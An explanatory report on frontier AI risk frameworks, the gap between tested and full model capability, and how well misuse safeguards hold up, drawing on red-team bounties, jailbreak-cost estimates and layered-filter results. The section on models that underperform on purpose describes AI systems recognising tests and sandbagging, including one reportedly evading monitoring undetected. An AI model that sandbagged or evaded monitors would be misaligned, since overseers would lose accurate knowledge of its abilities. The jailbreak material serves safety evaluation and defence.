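California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, leaves the choice of thresholds to the companies. Large developers must publish and follow a framework that describes how they decide whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, what protections they apply, and how they review whether those protections are adequate before releasing the model or using it extensively inside the company. A catastrophe here means a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage.

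The state can fine a company that breaks its own framework, but the law doesn't limit residual risk or require a margin. A careful company with precise commitments therefore faces more legal risk than one whose commitments are too vague to break, which gives companies a reason not to publish numbers.

### The frameworks compared

| Framework | What triggers action | What permits release | Margin on capability | Margin on residual risk | Is any margin a number? |
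|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, version 3.1 | An alert threshold, or a Tracked or Critical level | The model has reached no level, or its residual risk is acceptable and its weights are secure enough | Alert thresholds slightly below the critical levels | Staff may consider later improvement and safeguard failure | No |
| OpenAI, version 2 | High, or Critical during development | The model is below High, or safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk | Test results count as a lower bound | None stated | No |
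| EU Code of Practice | Risk tiers that the company defines | The company finds every risk acceptable with a safety margin | Must allow for later improvement and weak tests | Must allow for safeguards that fail | No |
| California's SB 53 | Thresholds that the company defines | The company follows its own published review process | None required | None required | No |

Companies put numbers on some of their thresholds. For example, OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement includes a model that lets the company make a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keep up that pace for several months. But these frameworks don't quantify how far below a threshold a developer should stay. Anthropic used to set such a margin, a sixfold buffer, but dropped it in 2024.

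### When competitors are less careful

Each company also has to decide what to compare its model with. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes a static baseline, fixed at some date, from a marginal one that changes as other developers release models. A static baseline may hold back a careful company, while a marginal one allows small increases in risk to build up, which the Forum calls "risk creep".

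Google and OpenAI use both fixed and moving baselines, at different points. Google defines its misuse levels by comparison with a world without generative AI, and OpenAI's High level for weapons compares the model with the tools available in 2021. Because these baselines are fixed, a careless rival can't stop a model from crossing the capability thresholds. The companies use a moving baseline later, when they decide how strong the safeguards must be.

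This is an advantage over a single limit on marginal risk, because the company still has to acknowledge that its model is dangerous. But the company may not have to do much about that danger if the standard for safeguards has fallen.

Google may consider whether another public model has reached the same level with weaker safeguards, in which case its own release is less likely to add much risk. Similar reasoning can lower the security it recommends for the weights. The framework does not require Google to announce that it has relied on this comparison or to remain safer than the rival.

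OpenAI attaches stricter conditions. It may relax its safeguards only if it rigorously confirms that another developer has released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, and only if relaxing them does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to show that they are.

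The last condition can be met with weak safeguards, because it only requires a company to be more protective than its rival. If a rival's filters fail on half of all harmful requests, a company whose filters fail on 45% of them still qualifies. Any stricter limit has to come mainly from OpenAI's condition on overall risk, and OpenAI itself judges whether an increase is meaningful.

Other companies' wording varied in 2025. According to the Forum, Meta asked whether a model enabled outcomes that people could not achieve with existing tools, including other frontier models. Microsoft counted open-weight models among those existing tools, and Amazon compared its models with public research and tools. Anthropic now allows the comparison too, but requires itself to disclose it. A dangerous open-weight release could therefore loosen the rules at several companies at once.

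The two legal texts give rivals less weight. The EU Code's rules on acceptance cover risks from the company's own model and do not expressly allow it to accept more risk because a competitor is careless. SB 53 excludes harm from information that is already public in much the same form, but only if it is available from a source other than an AI model of this kind. A developer in California can therefore use a textbook, but not a rival's chatbot, as the baseline.

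### Two tests, one judgement

A fair objection is that two thresholds may offer less protection than they appear to. At OpenAI, the same panel reviews the evidence on capability and on safeguards, and the same executive makes the final decision on both. Google relies on expert judgement to decide whether a model is close to a critical level, and again to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If the people involved are too optimistic, or under pressure to release, they can underestimate the risk at both thresholds.

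Residual risk depends partly on what the model could do if its safeguards failed, so a capability test that misses something makes the estimates of both capability and residual risk too low. In the worked example, a threefold error in the capability score produces a threefold error in the expected number of attacks.

Developers who underestimate a model's capability can also leave it without safeguards. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that monitoring was not running on the model that broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered most dangerous, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated the model's capability. Two checks would not have caught this error independently, because OpenAI used its estimate of the model's capability to decide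 where to apply the safeguards.

The release criteria are also vague. OpenAI requires risk to be sufficiently minimised and Google requires it to be at an "acceptable level", but an outsider can't use either standard to name, before testing begins, a result that would stop the release. The blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that OpenAI's framework also doesn't discuss the details of its capability tests.

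Defenders of the current frameworks have a reasonable argument against numerical risk limits. The Forum notes that estimates of frontier AI risk are mostly qualitative, and a precise limit on the yearly chance of catastrophe would be of little use if the estimate compared with it could be wrong by a factor of 50.

This is partly right, but it applies far more to the final estimate of risk than to the margins. A company can observe how much more capability outsiders got out of its earlier models than its own testers did. It can also count how often its safeguards failed in the months after a release and compare that with its predictions. The ratio from either comparison could serve as a first numerical margin, which the company could revise with each new model, without calculating the probability of a pandemic.

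Separate reports on capability and safeguards make this kind of checking easier, even under today's vague standards. A critic can accept OpenAI's capability score for a model and still dispute the company's confidence in its filters. OpenAI's staff must already set a required result for every safeguard in a Safeguards Report. If the company published those requirements before testing and the measured results afterwards, withholding details that would help an attacker, readers could at least see whether a safeguard had met its target.

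## How close testing comes to a model's full capability

Capability thresholds and estimates of deployed risk both depend on measuring what a model can do without its safeguards. Testers have limited time and money, so an attacker with better tools or another year to experiment may get more out of the same weights, even though developers often describe the measurement as a worst case. Researchers call the difference between measured and full capability the elicitation gap. Several groups have measured parts of it, and their results range from almost nothing to a factor of seven.

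### Why a score is a lower bound

Better prompts, tools and repeated attempts can make a model more capable after training. In July 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published a guide to these techniques, *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*. According to the guide, testers can also have copies of a model criticise each other's work, or build a scaffold, which is software that runs the model in a loop and organises how it plans, acts and checks its work.

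In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt to compare such techniques on a single scale. For each technique, they estimated how much extra training compute would have improved the model by the same amount. If a web browser raises a model's score from 40% to 55%, and reaching 55% without it would take five times the training compute, the browser is worth a fivefold increase in compute. Using published results, they estimated that most techniques were worth more than a fivefold increase and some more than a twentyfold one. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training, so people who could not afford to train such a model could still improve one.

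A model that succeeds in a test proves that it can do the task. Failing is much weaker evidence that it can't, because the model might have succeeded with another prompt, a better tool or more time, or it might have been unlucky. A model that fails five independent attempts could still plausibly have a true success rate as high as 45%, since a model with that rate would fail all five about one time in 20.

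Attackers can also keep trying. If each attempt has an independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt independently has a 5% chance of success, ten attempts give a 40% chance of at least one success and fifty give 92%. Real attempts are less independent than this, because a model that lacks a necessary skill will fail every time. The attacker also has to recognise a success. Someone who breaks into a computer system knows it immediately, but a novice in a laboratory may be unable to tell which of ten answers is right.

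### More computing time

Models process text in short pieces called tokens, and testers usually limit how many a model may use on each attempt. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, raised these limits for 12 models across seven tests. They let the models summarise their earlier work when they ran out of room, and submit up to 999 answers in one attempt. On the five tests outside cybersecurity, six models from Anthropic and OpenAI made the following average gains:

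| Test | Usual limit (tokens) | Raised limit (tokens) | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many subjects) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
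| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains on the first two tests varied greatly between models, and the FrontierMath set contained only 12 problems. The two software tests already allowed millions of tokens, which may be why raising the limit added so little. HealthBench scores barely improved even though the starting limit was very low, so raising the limit doesn't help with every kind of task.

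Models do much better on hacking tests when they can use more tokens. All ten models that AISI ran on a set of 71 hacking challenges were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026 with the security company Irregular, reports that models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million. At the higher limit, an attempt cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. A criminal could easily afford that for one valuable target, but it is harder for testers, who have to pay for several attempts at each of many tasks.

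AISI also expresses these results as a time horizon, its estimate of how long a skilled person would need for the hacking tasks that a model completes 80% of the time. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the leading models' time horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14. One of AISI's simulated network attacks would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model finished it with fewer than 30 million tokens. With a limit below that, every model would have failed the test, including those that can complete the attack.

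Newer models generally gain more from extra time than older ones, so a time limit that was adequate for last year's model may be too short for its successor.

### Retesting a model with better tools

The most direct way to measure the gap between a model's test results and its full capability is to retest the model with a better set-up. METR (2026) did this with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. Critics had suspected that METR's general-purpose scaffolds held the models back, so METR compared those scaffolds with Claude Code and Codex, the coding tools that Anthropic and OpenAI had built for their own models.

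The specialised tools made no significant difference to either model's time horizon. When METR repeatedly resampled its results, Claude Code beat METR's scaffold in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex beat it in 14.5%. Raising the token limit for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code from 8 million to 32 million barely changed METR's preliminary result. The tools may not have helped because companies design them for people who check in on the work, while METR's tests run without anyone watching.

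*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) found a much larger gap. Starace ran five models with three scaffolds on GAIA, a set of tasks involving web searches, reading files and reasoning in several steps. On the harder of the two levels tested, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 28 percentage points higher with its best scaffold than with its worst. That figure excludes runs affected by a software fault, and counting them as failures reduces the gap to 14 points. The simplest scaffold also had a different web tool, which may explain part of the gap. GPT-5.5's score varied by only 6 points across scaffolds.

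On the harder tasks, Opus 4.7 gained more from the structured scaffolds than Anthropic's weaker models did, although Starace had predicted that the choice of scaffold would matter less for stronger models. Developers therefore can't assume that the gap will close as models improve.

The different starting points help reconcile these results. METR's first tests allowed at least 8 million tokens, while AISI's sevenfold gain started from 2.5 million. When the first test allows more tokens, there is less capability left to find in a retest. The starting point may not explain the whole difference, though, because METR used software tasks and AISI used hacking tasks. An older result that Starace cites fits the same pattern. Claude Sonnet 3.5 solved 33% of the problems in a coding test with little elicitation and 62% with a lot.

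### OpenAI's attempt at a worst case

OpenAI's researchers tried to find gpt-oss's worst-case capability by retraining the model as an attacker might. They compared the retrained model with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, and with OpenAI's closed model o3. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its High level, so if the retrained gpt-oss was no more capable than o3, it was presumably below High too.

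Wallace and colleagues found that the retrained model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's own biology tests and scored lower on the others. Much of its improvement over the released version came from browsing the web better and no longer refusing requests. It still did worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, ran four more tests, and the retrained model did about as well as o3 on average. It scored 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1 with a browser.

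Retraining made less difference to hacking. The researchers used 264 practice challenges, but the gain on professional-level challenges was within the margin of error. Every version of gpt-oss scored no higher than o3, and no model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. Other techniques, such as having the model choose between several possible next steps, added at most four points. The researchers estimate that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional-level challenge to solve 75% of them. Someone searching public code for flaws could make that many attempts, but an attacker trying to stay unnoticed on a live system probably could not.

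Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities already available but would not significantly advance the frontier. The result contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

The researchers did not retrain the rival open-weight models, so they probably overstated how much gpt-oss added, which errs on the side of caution. But the comparison with o3 depends on OpenAI having judged o3 correctly. The researchers also acknowledge that their training data were limited, that their tools were basic, and that an attacker might gain more by adding back the biology texts OpenAI had filtered out.

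The finding that extra training and repeated attempts did little to improve gpt-oss's hacking may not apply to later models. Most of gpt-oss's failures came from general weaknesses, such as wasting time on slow commands or giving up too early. The models AISI tested in 2026 made much better use of long attempts.

### Models that underperform on purpose

All these methods assume that the model is trying to do well. A model that recognises a test might deliberately underperform (sandbag), perhaps because someone has trained it to hide an ability or because a high score would lead to restrictions it has learned to avoid. METR (2026) reports that AI systems typically recognise when they are being tested and can choose to behave better.

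If a model sandbags, or deliberately underperforms, its score is still a lower bound on its capability, because it can't fake success at a task it is unable to do. But more testing effort may no longer narrow the gap between the score and the model's full capability. Testers who double the token limit and see no improvement would normally conclude that the model is near its full capability, but a model that is holding back could produce the same result. A margin based on past elicitation gaps would not cover this, because those gaps came from models that were presumably trying.

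Testers have some ways to look for deliberate underperformance. They can compare a model's results on dangerous tasks with its results on harmless ones that need the same skills, or read its written reasoning for signs that it is holding back. They can also train it on the tasks and reward correct answers, so that underperforming earns it less reward. None of these methods is certain to work. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra, when instructed to evade monitoring, could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected.

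### When tests overstate the danger

A test can also make a model look more dangerous than it would be when an attacker uses it. In many biology tests, the model directly answers questions that experts wrote in technical language. A novice has to know what to ask, notice when an answer is wrong, and then do the physical work.

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) studied 57 novices who worked on digital biology problems for up to 13 hours. Some had access to several leading models from 2025, and others only to the internet. With the models, accuracy rose from about 5% to more than 17%, and the odds of a correct answer were 4.16 times as high. Novices with models also did better than experts without them on three of the four tests that had expert results.

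But the models often scored higher without the novices. On a molecular biology test, the best model scored 49% by itself, while novices with access to models scored 25%. Humanity's Last Exam was an exception, with the novices scoring 28% and the best model 21%. A person can therefore improve a model's performance, but on most of these tests the novices got less out of the models than an automated test did.

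The gap was wider in a real laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which 153 people with little or no laboratory experience spent eight weeks on tasks that model the steps of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without safety classifiers.

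Four people in the group with models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the group without. People with models did somewhat better at growing cells (69% succeeded, against 55%) and tended to get further through the other tasks. The researchers pooled all the results and estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that models made success less likely, to 2.62.

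Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. About 40% of the people with access to models never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failed experiment might have helped a model find the problem. People who used the models more were no more successful at growing cells.

The result surprised most forecasters. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a survey of 47 biosecurity and virology experts and 30 superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting events). Hong and colleagues report the forecast as 12% of people finishing without models and 27% with them.

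So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Hong and colleagues also warn against treating their result as a worst case. Their participants had four hours of training in using models and no specialised tools, and the models dated from mid-2025.

Anthropic's trial of Claude Opus 4 shows how much a model's measured effect depends on the task. The trial measured help with acquiring biological weapons, and *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists the result as a 2.53-fold improvement, compared with 1.70-fold for Claude Sonnet 4. People also used Opus 4, among other models, in the laboratory trial. A developer that treated the 2.53-fold figure as the model's effect on someone's chance of making a weapon would probably have overestimated the danger.

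The scoring of automated tests can have a similar effect. McFadyen and colleagues counted a problem as solved if any of a model's submissions was correct. When they counted only the first or last answer in runs where the model got no feedback, success rates fell on most tests. Counting any correct submission is reasonable for hacking, where an attacker can see whether an attempt has worked, but less so for advice that a novice can't check.

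### How large the margin should be

Testers underestimate what a model can do and overestimate what a novice can do with it, but the two errors may not cancel out because their sizes depend on the kind of harm. For hacking, AISI found large gains from extra computing time, and an AI agent can carry out much of an attack itself. For biology, the 2025 studies suggest that the larger gap is between a good answer and a successful experiment. A developer that subtracted one error from the other would need separate evidence for each threat and each type of attacker, since a state laboratory has fewer of the difficulties that held back the novices.

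The developer could instead add a margin to its estimate of what the model can do, and separately estimate how much of that ability a particular attacker could use. AISI's protocol supports this approach by matching the amount of elicitation to different attackers' skills and resources.

When a score is still rising at the end of a test, developers can use the curve to estimate the minimum margin to leave between the score and a risk threshold. AISI found that success at hacking tasks rises by about the same amount each time the token limit doubles. To illustrate the danger of low limits, it describes a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 percentage points per doubling. If the trend continued, the model would reach about 53% with a billion tokens, so a developer with a threshold of 50% should not treat a score of 30% as safely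 below it. The trend could flatten first, but some models do benefit from that many tokens. AISI cites a test by the research group Epoch AI in which a recent model used up to a billion tokens to rebuild existing software, and made progress that earlier models could not.

The retests give a rough idea of the remaining gap. It was close to zero in METR's retest, but in AISI's it was about sevenfold in the length of task that leading models could complete. A developer that tests hacking with a low token limit therefore needs a margin of several times the measured time horizon. A developer that has already tried large budgets and good tools can justify a smaller margin if its results have stopped improving. Anthropic's former sixfold buffer in effective compute would have covered a technique worth five times the training compute, but not one worth twenty times.

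Margins also go out of date. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the time horizon of leading models in hacking was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, and Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 have since significantly exceeded that trend. A fourfold margin, which is two doublings, would last 16 months at the first rate but just over nine at the second. AISI later found that recent progress looked about 60% faster when it gave models 50 million tokens instead of 2.5 million. If the same speed-up applied to the 4.7-month estimate, a fourfold margin would last about six months.

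These periods show how soon a margin that was adequate for the previous model might become too small for a new one. METR has allowed for such progress in its own assessments. It judged that further development of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max would pose low risk based partly on an aggressive projection of progress over the next six months, though it could not rule out a sudden break in the trend.

Evidence that tests overstate the danger also becomes outdated quickly and takes a long time to replace. METR (2026) reports that the laboratory trial cost $1.9 million and took a four-person team more than a year, and that four new frontier models appeared while it was running. METR suggests running such trials about twice a year to check the results of faster tests. Until there is a newer trial, the 2025 result is weak grounds for reducing the margin on a model released in late 2026.

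An older model's margin can also shrink without any change to its weights, as better scaffolds appear and computing gets cheaper. A company that runs the model on its own servers can respond by retesting it and strengthening the safeguards. If the company has published the weights, the original margin has to allow for every tool that people will build while copies of the model remain in use.

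## How much risk safeguards remove, and how well that is known

A developer that knows what a model can do without safeguards still has to estimate how much of that ability attackers will be able to use after release. It usually pays red-teamers to attack the protected model and records how often they succeed or how long they take. These results depend heavily on who attacks and which safeguards are running.

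### What the tests measure

Developers and outside testers rely on four main measures:

| Measure | What it tells the developer | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate under attack | The share of known attack prompts that fail | New attacks, and attackers who adapt and try again |
| Expert hours to defeat the safeguards | How much skilled work a successful attack takes | How many people will try, and whether one of them will publish the method |
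| Detection and response time | How long an attacker can use a gap before it closes | Attacks that nobody notices |
| Wrongly blocked requests | The cost to legitimate users | Whether the safeguards stop attackers |

A refusal rate can overstate how well a system is protected, because attackers can keep trying. Even if a system stops 99% of attack prompts, 100 independent attempts have a 63% chance of at least one success.

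Some jailbreaks also make the model less capable, so an attack can look more useful than it is. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) applied two attacks to Claude Opus 4 while it answered difficult science questions. Its score fell from 74% to 32% with one attack and to 49% with the other. The difference suggests that attackers could find methods that reduce the model's capability less.

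Average rates of wrongly blocked requests don't show which users are most affected. A filter that blocks 0.05% of all traffic may block much of a specialist's work. In a biosecurity screening test, *BioFirewall* (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused to engage with 37.6% of the harmless biological sequences, while Claude Opus 4.8 refused 6.6%. Their refusal rates for toxin sequences were much closer, at 83% and 76%.

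### Anthropic's filters in 2025 and 2026

Anthropic has published unusually detailed results for its filters, called Constitutional Classifiers, which it trains on artificial examples based on a written list of allowed and forbidden content. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports a test in which 10,000 machine-generated attack prompts succeeded 86% of the time against Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone and 4.4% of the time with the filters on. The filters therefore stopped about 95% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. They increased the computing power needed by 23.7% and refusals of ordinary requests by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations.

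Human attackers were a harder test. Anthropic first offered up to $15,000 to anyone who could get a prototype to answer ten forbidden questions with a single jailbreak. Over two months, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours trying, and none succeeded. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical.

In February 2025 Anthropic opened a more usable version of its filters to the public for a week, and 339 people spent about 3,700 hours in total attacking it. Nobody got answers to all eight questions in the first five days, but four people did after that, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic notes that the demonstration was easier than a real attack because an automated grader immediately told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, and because the company did not repair the filters during the week.

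Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic later compared four versions of the system. They counted a high-risk vulnerability whenever an attack got answers to more than five of eight weapons questions, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| Version | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 100,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| First generation, separate filters for questions and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 |
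| One filter that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 |
| A cheap filter that passes suspicious cases to a stronger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 |
| Final version, which also reads the model's internal activity | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final version adds about 1% to computing costs and refuses 0.05% of harmless requests, both much lower than for the 2025 system. Red-teamers spent 1,700 hours on it without finding a universal jailbreak.

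The gain in protection is less certain because the counts are small. If the first and final versions were equally strong, a result at least this favourable to the final one would occur by chance about 15% of the time. The bounty rules and the questions also changed between tests. A bounty programme does not attract every kind of attacker. Nobody in the programme found a universal jailbreak for the third version, but experts outside it did, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

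### What outside testers find

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has broken through the safeguards of every system it has tested, but doing so now takes longer. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says the time AISI's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose roughly 40-fold between one model generation and the next, from minutes to several hours. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* limits this finding to the models with the strongest safeguards and to certain kinds of request.

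Protection is very uneven, even within one model. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by the head of AISI's red team, gives an example in which a jailbreak for biological misuse took about five hours and one for other harmful content took about ten minutes. Models with public weights were 15 times easier to break than closed ones. Davies found almost no relationship between a model's general ability and its resistance to jailbreaks, and attributes improved resistance to the effort companies put into safeguards. A developer therefore can't assume that its next model will be better protected just because it is more capable.

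In 2026, AI safeguards against hacking could still be bypassed within hours. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI took six hours to develop a jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI supplied.

AISI's times are not estimates of how long a criminal would need, because its testers may know far more about the system. When they tested OpenAI's biological safeguards, OpenAI gave them unreleased prototypes, access to the reasoning of its monitoring models, and versions of the model with some protections removed. It also switched off some safeguards so they could examine others separately. This is a sensible way to find weaknesses quickly, but it makes the times harder to interpret.

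FAR.AI, a research non-profit, instead estimated how much a low-effort attacker would have to spend. It ran several hundred thousand automatically assembled prompts against four models and counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) puts the cost of finding one at $58 for Grok 4.5 and under $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimates that finding one with its tools would probably cost more than $14,000. A skilled attacker would do better, since expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold for some models.

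If one model refuses an attacker's request, the attacker can try another. Strong safeguards on Fable 5 therefore lower the risk from Fable 5 by more than they lower the total risk, as long as a similarly capable model is available for $58 worth of effort.

### Four results for GPT-5.6 Sol

GPT-5.6 Sol has been through several safeguard tests, with very different results:

- SecureBio, the non-profit that also tested gpt-oss, put biology requests to a version with safeguards. The model refused 66.2% of those that SecureBio thought it should refuse and answered 99% of the harmless ones.
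- In OpenAI's own test of fixed attack prompts, the model refused only 5.8% of those in a high-risk biology category.
- FAR.AI's automated attacks produced no universal jailbreak.
- AISI found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of testing before release, some of them within hours, according to Penligent's *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, a security company's account of OpenAI's system card. OpenAI says it fixed the ones AISI reported.

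The second result is less alarming than it looks, because OpenAI ran that test without the filters that protect the released product and used prompts that attacker models had written specifically to defeat earlier GPT models. A newer model, GPT-6 Astra, refused more than 90% of the same attacks. That was partly because OpenAI had trained it against similar attacks, although half of the prompts came from an attacker model that OpenAI had kept out of the training.

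FAR.AI's result is the most relevant to the risk from an amateur with a small budget, and AISI's is the most relevant to the risk from a skilled and persistent attacker. Together they suggest that the best current safeguards stop most casual misuse but only delay experts. To get a probability of harm from any of the four results, a developer has to estimate how much the delay matters.

### From red-team hours to an estimate of risk

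Clymer and colleagues set out a method for this in their example safety case. The formula they use treats safeguards as a delay, and the safety case explains where the delay comes from:

1. The developer chooses a limit on risk and a specific route to harm. In the example, the attacker is a novice with less than $30,000 who spends more than two weeks on the attempt.
2. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represents the help this person would need.
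3. Red-teamers try to get useful answers with the safeguards on. The developer scores each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as good as the unprotected model's) and records how many requests each tester completes over time.
4. A second team measures how long it takes to get a new account after a ban. The developer adds that time to the first team's results, because real bans would keep interrupting the main test.
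5. The developer combines the results into a curve showing how much time an attacker loses for a given number of requests, and extends it beyond the length of the test.
6. It adds this lost time to the time the attack would take with an unprotected model. It then estimates how many attackers would persist that long, how many would succeed and how much damage they would do.

A simplified example shows how the last step works. Suppose a novice needs 60 answers and can get two a day from an unprotected model, so the project takes 30 days. Suppose also that half of the remaining attackers give up every 30 days, and that everyone who gets all 60 answers has the same chance of success. Without safeguards, half of the attackers will get all the answers. If safeguards add a day for each answer, the project takes 90 days and only one in eight attackers will finish, so the risk falls fourfold.

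A universal jailbreak changes this result because the attacker has to find it only once. In the tests by Cunningham and colleagues, universal jailbreaks for the first-generation filters took an average of 27 hours to find. If a novice could find one in four working days, the project would take 34 days and about 46% of attackers would finish, so the safeguards would remove only 9% of the risk.

But if the developer detects and closes each jailbreak within a day, the attacker needs a new one for every two answers. Thirty searches of four days each would bring the project to 150 days. About 3% of attackers would finish, and the risk would be 16 times lower than with no safeguards. Red-teamers take four days to find a jailbreak in both cases, so most of the protection comes from detection and repair, which Anthropic left out of its 2025 demonstration. Later searches might be quicker, which would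 reduce the benefit.

### The assumptions behind the estimate

Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some of their assumptions are false, but argue that a developer can choose values that err on the side of caution. Several of them largely determine the result:

- **The attack is slow.** Besides the problem of response time, the method is hard to apply to a harm that needs only a few answers.
- **The red team is at least as good as the attackers.** The example pays testers well for success and gives them no shares in the company, since shareholders might prefer the model to pass.
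- **The requests are representative.** This is difficult when there are many routes to the same harm, as in hacking.
- **Attempts are independent and their number is fixed.** A published jailbreak would undermine both assumptions, since it might also encourage people who would otherwise not have tried.
- **Safeguards stay in place.** The example assumes that nobody outside the company is likely to be both motivated and able to remove them.

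Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. They also warn that using very cautious values for every input may cause repeated false alarms. The method is still useful for finding the inputs that matter most. In the example above, a developer that spent its whole budget on more red-teaming would have missed the importance of repair time.

### Layers that fail together

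Developers usually combine several safeguards, but their failure rates can be multiplied only if they fail independently. In that case, if refusal training, a filter on questions and a filter on answers each stop 90% of attacks, one attack in 1,000 will get past all three.

Now suppose that 1% of attacks use a technique that defeats all three safeguards at once, which engineers call a common-cause failure. About 1.1% of attacks will then get through, 11 times the 0.1% expected if the safeguards failed independently. Improving each safeguard to stop 99% of the other attacks would barely help, because the shared weakness would still let through 1%.

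In Anthropic's first generation of filters, one filter checked the question and another checked the answer, so an attack could succeed if each looked harmless by itself. In the 2026 tests, a single filter that read both together had fewer than half as many high-risk vulnerabilities per attempt, although that comparison also rests on small counts. The single filter used about 50% more computing.

Developers can try to make safeguards less likely to fail together. OpenAI trains its models' biology refusals separately from its filters to "decorrelate" the two. Anthropic found that a filter on the model's internal activity and a filter on the text each caught attacks the other missed. But separate training gives less protection if the same attacks are missing from both sets of training examples.

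The Frontier Model Forum describes testing safeguards both singly and in combination. Single tests help locate a fault, but only a combined test measures how often all the safeguards fail at once. Anthropic's 2025 figure of 4.4% is useful because it covers the model and its filters together. Multiplying separate results would have required an assumption about how the failures were related.

### Safeguards after release

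Safeguards can weaken within days of release, as more people look for gaps. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* reports that the US government shut down access to Claude Fable 5 days after launch because of an alleged jailbreak for a narrow set of hacking tasks. Amazon researchers found the jailbreak, according to CybersecAsia. Anthropic later restored the model with an updated filter, which it said blocked that exploit in more than 99% of cases. This is good evidence about one known exploit, but it doesn't show how often the safeguards would fail against a new one.

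A repair can also make earlier test results out of date. OpenAI updated GPT-5.5's safeguards several times after AISI broke them, but AISI could not verify how well the final version worked. A new model can weaken an old safeguard, because filters based on a model's internal activity generally need retraining for each version. A company can also fail to run a filter, as Anthropic did with its contractors' traffic for almost a year.

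Safeguards can also improve after release. OpenAI tests new models against jailbreaks from earlier rounds, and the developer in Clymer and colleagues' example retrains its filters every 24 hours. Protection gets better or worse depending on whether the developer finds new jailbreaks before attackers can use them, which a refusal rate from before release doesn't measure.

Monitoring has a similar limit when the model itself acts harmfully. OpenAI's system for detecting misaligned behaviour runs while the model works and can pause or end a conversation. OpenAI warns that the system may miss such behaviour or intervene only after harmful actions have happened.

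### Stolen weights

Theft of a model's weights is an extreme common-cause failure because it defeats the filters, account bans and monitoring all at once. The stolen model keeps its refusal training, but according to the Frontier Model Forum, training on a few dozen harmful examples can sometimes undo it.

Developers can also filter dangerous material out of the training data, and this is harder to reverse than training the model to refuse. But someone who steals the model may be able to supply the missing knowledge in a prompt or through further training, and much of the science involved has legitimate uses that developers would want to preserve.

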